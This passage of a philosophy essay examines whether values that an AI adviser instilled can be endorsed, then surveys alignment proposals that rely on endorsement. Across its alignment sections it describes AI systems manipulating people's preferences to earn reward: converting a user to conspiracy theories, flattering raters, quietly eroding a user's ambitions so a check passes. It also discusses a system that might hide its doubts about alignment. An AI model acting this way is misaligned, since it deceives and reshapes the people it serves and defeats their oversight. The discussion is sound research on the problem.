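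None of the four differences is unique to AI. The compromised means of checking comes closest, because no earlier teacher could also be everyone's private partner in reflection. But this is a difference of degree, and a constructivist who disqualifies Larkham's new value because of it should also disqualify the values of any village whose priest came close to filling that role.

Some of the remaining differences concern the circumstances of the influences, not the influences themselves. Someone has to raise a child, whereas the residents were adults who already had values and could have managed without the adviser. Sharma and colleagues similarly treat children's deference to their parents as appropriate because children are still developing. They also compare AI assistants to doctors, who could easily abuse their patients' trust, and whose profession responds with ethical training and respect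 for patients' decisions. AI advisers lack rules like these now but may come to have them. Neither difference distinguishes the adviser's influence from upbringing for residents born after it arrived, since it was part of theirs.

Even if the comparison with upbringing fails, disqualifying the new value wouldn't by itself justify the old one. The residents learned the old value from parents who had an interest in it, in a town where nearly everyone agreed and few people had heard the case against it. If these features count against a value, the residents may have to treat both values as unproven.

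### Whose endorsement is it?

When we say that Larkham endorses its new value, we may only mean that most of its residents do. On Street's theory, each person's reasons come from that person's own standpoint, and a majority has no standpoint of its own. If Clare's father values his house and his independence above all else, he has reason to stay there whatever his neighbours have concluded, and the town's endorsement can't make the new value correct for him.

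Maclure accepts much of Street's theory but thinks it is too individualistic. He compares values to money and football tournaments, which exist only because people collectively accept them but which no single person can abolish. In his view, a society has a collective practical point of view, which its members inherit and argue within. This point of view contains conflicting values, which give people the means to criticize norms they consider unjust.

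This helps Clare's father. Maclure argues for legalizing assisted dying from judgments his society already accepts, such as that patients may refuse life-saving treatment. Someone in Larkham could argue similarly that if the town lets a dying man refuse treatment, it can hardly move him out of his house for his own good. If the argument works, the town's new value conflicts with its other beliefs, at least in the version that overrides parents' wishes.

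Maclure also thinks that new moral norms usually take hold only after people have struggled for them. Into the 1960s and later, Canada sent Indigenous children to residential schools that separated them from their families and forbade their languages. Few Canadians now defend this. In Maclure's account, Canadians changed their minds only after Indigenous peoples resisted and demanded recognition. In Larkham, by contrast, the parents who stood to lose their homes never forced anyone to answer them. This doesn't show that the new value is wrong, because Maclure is explaining how moral change happens, not setting a condition for correctness, but it suggests that the town's debates left something out.

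The weak point in his theory is its assumption that societies contain conflicting values. He admits that he could not criticize a society made up entirely of coherent Caligulas, but replies that actual societies aren't like this. He is right about that, but an adviser that slowly persuaded everyone in Larkham and answered every doubt would remove the disagreement his reply depends on.

On David Copp's (1995) view, a society's standpoint does not depend on what its members endorse. Copp explains in *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory* that the point of morality is to let people who live together get along, cope with shared difficulties, meet their needs and flourish. A moral code is justified for a society if and only if it would be rational for the society to choose it over any other. Copp regards this as a kind of realism, because facts about people's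 needs make moral claims true.

On this theory, neither Larkham's unanimous endorsement nor the adviser's methods would determine whether its new value is correct. The value is correct or incorrect depending on whether a town like Larkham meets its needs better with families or institutions looking after the old. That depends on things like how many trained nurses it has, how many adult children live nearby, and how the old people fare.

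Critics have objected that a society's needs might justify terrible codes. Swan (2004), in *Copping out on the Anything-Goes Objection*, explains Copp's reply. Copp's theory does imply that if a society's needs were different enough, a code that permitted torturing children would be justified there. But it doesn't imply that torturing children would be right in those circumstances, because the code that our society's actual needs justify forbids it everywhere. We can therefore condemn such a society by our own code, though this would be less comforting to people who lived there, since their own justified code would permit the torture. If Larkham became too poor to feed everyone, its needs might justify a code that was terrible for its old people.

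Copp's theory also doesn't fully protect a town from an adviser, because ten years of advice can change what the town needs. Suppose families have moved into smaller houses, the local nurses now work in the care homes, and nobody under fifty knows how to lift a frail man out of bed. Institutions may now be the only arrangement that works, even if family care would have been better ten years ago. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill reduces people's power over their lives only if they needed it to see clearly, judge what matters or act on their values. They don't count it as such a loss when people who navigate by satellite can no longer use the stars. Losing the ability to nurse a parent could be more serious, if people learn what a parent needs partly by looking after him.

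### Those who still disagree

Suppose one resident in ten still thinks families should look after their parents. What their disagreement shows depends on whether they used the adviser. If they never did, they may give some idea of what the town would think without it, though people who avoid new technology probably differed from their neighbours to begin with. If they used it as much as everyone else, the adviser evidently didn't make the new value irresistible, and the majority's agreement looks a little more like its own. Neither case shows that the majority is wrong, since almost any view has dissenters.

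The parents are the most important dissenters because they know what the arrangement is like. If most people who have lived in the care homes want to leave, that is evidence that the town has missed something, much as the freed slaves' testimony was evidence against restoring slavery. If most are glad to be there, that is evidence for the new value, but weaker evidence if the adviser also talks to them every day.

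We can also test an endorsement over time. A resident who endorsed the new value at forty, when it relieved her of a burden, may have to live with its drawbacks at eighty. If she still endorses it then, she does so knowing both its benefits and its drawbacks. If she doesn't, she may have discovered harms she hadn't seen, or her preference may have changed only because her interests did, so we would have to ask her why.

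Larkham's children are a weaker test. If they keep the value all their lives, their endorsement adds little to their parents', because they never knew the old value. If they reject it at twenty, it may never have fitted what people in the town cared about, or the children may be using a different adviser. We would learn more if they rejected it after visiting a town where families look after their parents, and could explain to their own parents what they had seen there.

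An adviser can also do harm by keeping values as they are. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems can go wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by preventing legitimate ones. If the adviser patiently talks every young resident out of her doubts, the town's endorsement will be very stable, but partly because the adviser removed the doubts that might have changed it.

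### Three separate complaints

Critics of Larkham could mean that its new value is wrong, that the residents aren't justified in trusting it, or that the company wronged them. People easily confuse these complaints because in the worst cases all three are true.

In the earlier version of the example, the adviser told residents that people live four years longer in care homes. Suppose that claim is false, but the homes do prevent many injuries, and most of the town's parents, if someone independent asked them, would choose trained staff over an exhausted daughter. The new value would then survive scrutiny with all the facts in view, and the Humean should call it correct for most residents. A realist might also think it correct. But the residents hold the value because of a lie, so they aren't justified in trusting it, and the company wronged them by lying to fill its beds. They are in the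 same position as the person who took the baobab pill in the example that Dale and Saad adapt.

A constructivist can't object that a basic value may have missed an independent truth, but she can say that the residents aren't justified in believing it would survive full scrutiny. In the town with guided reflection, ten years of agreement is poor evidence that the value would survive, because the adviser that helped produce it also decided which objections people took seriously. Suppose independent investigators later put every objection to the residents and tell them exactly how the adviser influenced them, and the residents still endorse the value. On the Humean view, the value was correct for them all along, but they weren't justified in being so sure of it before the investigation.

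The claim that the company wronged them is independent of both. Suppose flattery changed Clare's mind, and after learning this she thinks it over carefully with her brother and her father's doctor. She decides the care home is best, and her father agrees. She now has good reasons for her view, and it may well be correct. But the company still took advantage of her for money when she was tired and frightened about her father. As with the tyrant, a Kantian can say the managers had reason not to do this whatever they cared about, while a Humean can say so only if they valued something that counts against it, such as honesty.

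The new value could also be wrong even if residents hear sound reasoning from premises they all share and check it as well as anyone could. In that case they are probably justified in trusting the result, and nobody has wronged them. A realist can still think that a father's wish to stay in his own house matters more than any of them believes. A Humean can think so only if something in the residents' own standpoints supports giving his wish more weight.

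Each complaint calls for a different response. If the company wronged the residents, the town can make it sell the care homes or give up the adviser, without closing the homes or deciding whether families should take their parents back. If the residents aren't justified in trusting the new value, they should test it in ways the adviser doesn't control, for example by visiting other towns and talking to old people who have lived both at home and in a care home. Only the complaint that the value is wrong gives them a direct reason to abandon it. If the value passes all the tests, the residents can keep it, but the company will still owe them an apology.

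## Do alignment proposals built on endorsement avoid the problem?

Larkham's residents had to decide what to trust after an adviser had already changed them. Designers could try to build AI systems that never put people in that position. Several proposals for alignment, the task of making AI systems act on the right values or intentions, ask a system to serve what people would stand by rather than whatever they happen to want.

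Endorsement appeals to designers because raw preferences are a poor guide. Developers often train systems on people's choices and ratings, but people choose badly when misinformed or tired, and sometimes they want a thing only because the system got them to want it. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a ranking of preferences doesn't record why anyone holds them. A woman who puts her career before her family looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. Asking what she would endorse seems to separate the two cases, but other people and systems have already influenced her by the time she answers. So a proposal has to settle whose endorsement counts, when, and after what influence.

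### Humanity's improved wishes

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an early version of this idea, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A does what he asked without giving him what he wants. Yudkowsky thought a very powerful AI system should likewise look past humanity's requests. It should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those improved wishes agree. He hoped this would stop a few programmers from imposing their own moral opinions on everyone else.

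The system predicts what everyone would endorse, starting from people as they are, but no actual person gives that endorsement. The prediction can correct Fred's mistake about the boxes. It is less likely to undo a thorough change in someone's values, since a better-informed Beth might still be glad she was brainwashed. If AI systems had already shaped the public's values, the prediction would start from those values, and people's ideas of who they wished to be might have changed too.

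The prediction may also have no single result. Different arguments can convince a woman depending on her mood and the order in which she hears them. If two equally good extrapolations attribute different wishes to her, the designers have to pick one, and her values may not determine which.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

An AI system that works with people for years also changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't worried. Alice ends up content with the assistant's influence,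 though it would have horrified her at the start.

Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, a system takes a series of actions, each of which can change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores every step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score. The extended model adds the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how she would score each step, and the system's actions can change it. A policy can then earn a high score by doing what the person wants, or by changing her so that she wants what the system is doing.

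In the paper's main example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, and believing Bob scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores zero and that each step is scored by Bob's state at that step. Showing him the theories three times in a row then earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by converting him. The paper proves a more general result for simple cases where there are two sets of preferences and the change can't be reversed. If changing the person raises the long-run average reward, a system that scores each moment by the person's current view will change them, provided it plans far enough ahead.

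The paper compares eight objectives that a designer might choose. They differ mainly in which version of the person does the scoring. If Bob starts out ordinary, they work out like this:

| Objective | Who scores each step | What the best policy does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Converts him, if there are more than two steps |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Converts him, even if there is only one step |
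| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been by then without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is at that step, and the system ignores later steps | Leaves him alone |
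| Privileged reward | Whichever Bob the designer considers right | Depends on the designer |
| ParetoUD | Every Bob he could become | Leaves him alone |

Carroll and colleagues think existing methods resemble the first two rows. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks score each moment by the user's view at that moment. Chatbot developers often ask people to compare finished answers, then train the model towards the preferred ones, which is close to the final-reward objective. Because the raters judge an answer after reading it, a model can gain by flattering them or hiding information.

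Most of the other objectives leave ordinary Bob alone, but they do worse in other cases. If Bob already believes the theories when the system first interacts with him, the initial-reward objective will keep him a believer, and if he loses his belief, the system will try to restore it. The same objective can also push people away from their initial state. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. The system encourages him to write and continues to do so when he is miserable. An objective that ignores later steps may favour clickbait because it does not count the user's later disappointment.

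Scoring by the views Bob would have developed without the system avoids some of this, but it assumes those views are good enough, even though Bob might have become a believer on his own and the Klansman might never have left the Klan.

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, is the paper's own proposal. A policy qualifies only if every version of the person would think it at least as good as having no system. The designer then chooses a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This guarantees that the system harms no version by that version's own standards, but it also gives each version a veto. Ordinary Bob and believing Bob disagree so much that the system can't do anything. The young Klansman would likewise veto an AI system that could argue him out of his racism. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious, and suggest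 that when it permits nothing, designers should reconsider whether to build the system.

They also observe that the influence may seem desirable if we tell a different story about the same mathematics, which matters for any purely formal test of endorsement. If we keep all the numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with the experiences that made the Klansman decent, most people will want the system to exert its influence. So the structure of a person's changing preferences doesn't always show which version of him should judge.

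### Passing the test by changing the judge

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) try to limit AI systems' influence on people, which they accept is inevitable. They take the term "constructive" from psychology and the social sciences, where constructivists hold that people form knowledge and preferences through interaction. The paper doesn't apply constructivist metaethics.

The system tries to improve a person's well-being, subject to several constraints. One of them, "reflective endorsement", scores the whole course of events from the preferences the person has at the end. In slightly simplified notation, a policy is admissible only if

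D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε.

Here τ is the trajectory, which is everything that happened, including changes in the person. θ_T is her preference state at the final time T. D measures how dissatisfied she is with the trajectory, judged by those final preferences, and is high if she thinks a readily available alternative would have been better. ε is how much dissatisfaction the designer will tolerate.

Suppose Lena wants to write a novel this year and asks an AI assistant to help. Dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 100, and the designer sets ε at 20. Under an honest policy, the assistant helps her plan and draft. By December she has half a book, still cares about it, and can see that she wasted the summer, so her dissatisfaction is 30 and the policy fails. Under another policy, the assistant spends the year suggesting that ambition is vanity and that she deserves her evenings in front of the television. By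 December she has written nothing and no longer minds, so her dissatisfaction is 5 and the policy passes. In January, Lena would have scored that year at 90, but the formula doesn't include her January judgment.

This is a milder form of the weakness in the final-reward objective. Reflective endorsement is a constraint rather than the goal, so the assistant can change Lena but gets no direct reward for doing so. Whether it has any reason to change her depends on how it estimates her well-being. If the estimate relies heavily on how content she says she is, the second policy may also score higher on well-being.

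Kanwal and Tran have four other constraints, and some of them might stop the assistant.

- *Inner coherence* limits conflict between a person's layers of preference, such as her passing wants and her long-term commitments. This may even favour the second policy. As long as Lena wants to write, she has a conflict every time she turns on the television, and giving up the novel ends it.
- *Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to increase, on average, the factual errors that influence her preferences. It rules out telling her that publishers no longer buy first novels. It doesn't rule out flattery, or telling her truthfully how few first novels sell.
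- *Empowerment under uncertainty* asks the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. But an assistant that has made Lena settled and predictable is no longer unsure.
- *Bounded influence* compares her preferences with those she would have had under some baseline policy, and limits the gap between them.

Bounded influence is the best protection. Suppose the weight Lena gives to writing would stay at 0.8 without the assistant, but would fall by 0.05 a month to 0.2 under the second policy. If the gap between the two weights may never exceed 0.1, the policy breaks the limit in March, when the gap reaches 0.15. The constraint also caps the sum of the monthly gaps, which would come to 3.9 over the year. Kanwal and Tran describe the monthly limit as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula restricts the distance from the baseline, so the assistant couldn't avoid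 the limit by changing the weight slowly.

The limit would also stop an assistant that got a bored teenager to love books, unless the designer chose a more generous baseline. The paper allows for this, and says that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor. It also concedes that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. The designer then needs to know which changes would be improvements, and she can't learn that from a measure of distance.

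### Good changes and bad ones

Nora Ammann frames the question around legitimacy rather than distance. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she argues that human values are malleable, so designers can't treat them as fixed targets. A tight cap on influence would prevent some illegitimate changes, but it could also block legitimate ones, which she counts as a failure too. For example, the assistant might keep steering Lena back to her novel when she had good reasons to give it up. But designers need a test of legitimacy to apply Ammann's distinction.

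Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI systems could recognize good changes if they had richer information about values. They want to replace bare preferences, and loose instructions such as "be helpful", with what they call thick models of value, which record what a value is about, what justifies it and how it relates to other values. One possible test counts a new value as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. Alice's new attitude to food may correct an omission if she had been so anxious about her health that she never enjoyed a meal with friends, but not if the assistant just soothed her.

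An experiment by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues used a similar idea. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to quote the Bible against abortion. On reflection, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to trusted people with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by following one such value rather than another, and the researchers combined these judgments into a graph showing which values people considered wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and the result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

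This is an impressive level of agreement on such a divisive subject, but the endorsement comes from actual people at the time of the interview, after they have reflected with an AI system's help. If the interviewer steered them, their answers might not reveal it, and Edelman and colleagues list the difference between genuine moral help and subtle manipulation as an open research question. Participants also judge wisdom from their own standpoints, just as the planters on the slave island would say that the men who restored slavery had become wiser.

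### Could a system reason its way out of alignment?

All these proposals assume that once we have found the values people endorse, we should want AI systems to serve them. Dale and Saad ask whether that assumption holds if evolution has discredited some of those values. They imagine an engineer whose values are correct but whose evidence misleadingly suggests that evolution has debunked them. They think it's intuitively false that she should align the system with her values.

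Constructivism seems to protect our values from evolutionary debunking, since it denies that there is an independent moral truth that evolution could have led us away from. Dale and Saad doubt that this protection is complete. The claim that moral truths depend on our attitudes is itself a claim about morality, and evolution could have made us unreliable about that too. People may also give up a value when they learn where it came from. If a man would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once he learned how humans evolved to believe it, an AI system that acts on what he endorses today would be acting on a mistake.

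Debunking arguments could also change an AI system's own values. If developers keep these arguments out of training, a capable system may encounter them after deployment and revise its values then. If developers train it to accept some of them, it may apply them too broadly. For example, a system that learns to discount our bias towards our own species because it comes from tribalism might also discount the importance of friends and family.

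Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, thinks the aim of alignment conflicts with good philosophy while metaethics remains unsolved. In his December 2025 post *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, he starts from the idea that a good alignment researcher, human or AI, should understand the nature of values. Since philosophers haven't settled what that is, a competent researcher should be uncertain about it. But some plausible views imply that an AI system shouldn't always serve human values. If there are objective moral truths, the system should presumably follow them when they conflict with people's wishes. If an agent's real values are the ones it would reach through its own reflection, the system's might differ from any human's. So a system that reasons well about ethics can't be certain that it should be aligned with us.

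Dai worries that training a system to be aligned will therefore damage its reasoning. It might adopt strong anti-realism, because that fits best with being sure that alignment isn't wrong. It might claim to be uncertain about ethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might conclude that it shouldn't be so certain and hide the conclusion. Dai assumes a system's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does, and he is still unsure how much weight to give the argument.

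The argument is strongest against the demand for perfect alignment. A doctor may be unsure whether morality is objective and still reliably respect her patients' decisions, because most of the views she takes seriously require it. An AI system might be reliable in the same way. This is less reassuring for a system far more capable than the people it serves, since it may often think that they are making serious mistakes. One reader of Dai's post suggested dividing the work among systems, with some doing philosophy, others planning on behalf of people or institutions, and others just following instructions. *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI* presents another reply, which is that we could ask an aligned system to do the thinking for us if it were at least as good at metaethics as we are. But if Dai is right, a system that is good at metaethics will be harder to align, so we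 can't assume we will have such an assistant.

In another post, *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, Dai recalls a colleague who invented his own random number generator for a product, against the standard advice to use methods that have survived many attempts to break them. Designers who build on one theory of value take a similar risk, but they have no well-tested alternative, so the safest course may be to look for designs that work whichever theory is true.

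### What the proposals take for granted

A developer could follow any of these proposals without accepting constructivism. A realist could support coherent extrapolated volition as a good way to find the moral truth, or just as a fair compromise between people who disagree about it. The proposal becomes constructivist only if someone adds that the extrapolated wishes are correct because people would reach them. Carroll and colleagues stay neutral on constructivism, since they compare objectives and argue that choosing between them takes a value judgment. Kanwal and Tran are further from thoroughgoing constructivism than their title suggests. The well-being their system tries to promote includes objective dimensions of human flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, and a thoroughgoing constructivist can't take those dimensions as given.

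Edelman and colleagues come closest to constructivism. They say they don't want to impose any single vision of the good life, and some of the tests they discuss depend on what counts as an improvement from the valuer's own perspective, or on what people could justify to one another. But they present these tests as options for designers, and a realist could use the same tests as evidence of which values are correct.

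In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) sets aside the question of which values are correct and treats alignment as a problem of governance, asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. He relies on institutions that let people contest how the systems affecting them work. This is sensible, but people may see nothing to contest if the system itself has made them content.

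Several proposals include a historical condition. Bounded influence evaluates Lena's preferences partly by how far the assistant moved them. Ammann requires that changes be legitimate, and Edelman and colleagues distinguish reconsidering a value from drifting away from it under pressure. Kanwal and Tran say that their constraints are normative choices and aren't uniquely correct, but they don't try to answer Ilya, who could still ask why his approval should count for less because his schools produced it.

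Designers can use Williams's principle to defend a narrower condition without answering Ilya. If the assistant can raise Lena's approval by changing her, her approval in December is poor evidence that it served her well. Realists and constructivists can both accept this, and it justifies asking people outside the system's influence to check its work and keeping a record of what Lena wanted in January. But if she sincerely says in December that she is glad to be rid of the novel, designers can't tell from the record whether the assistant should now help her relax or remind her of the book.
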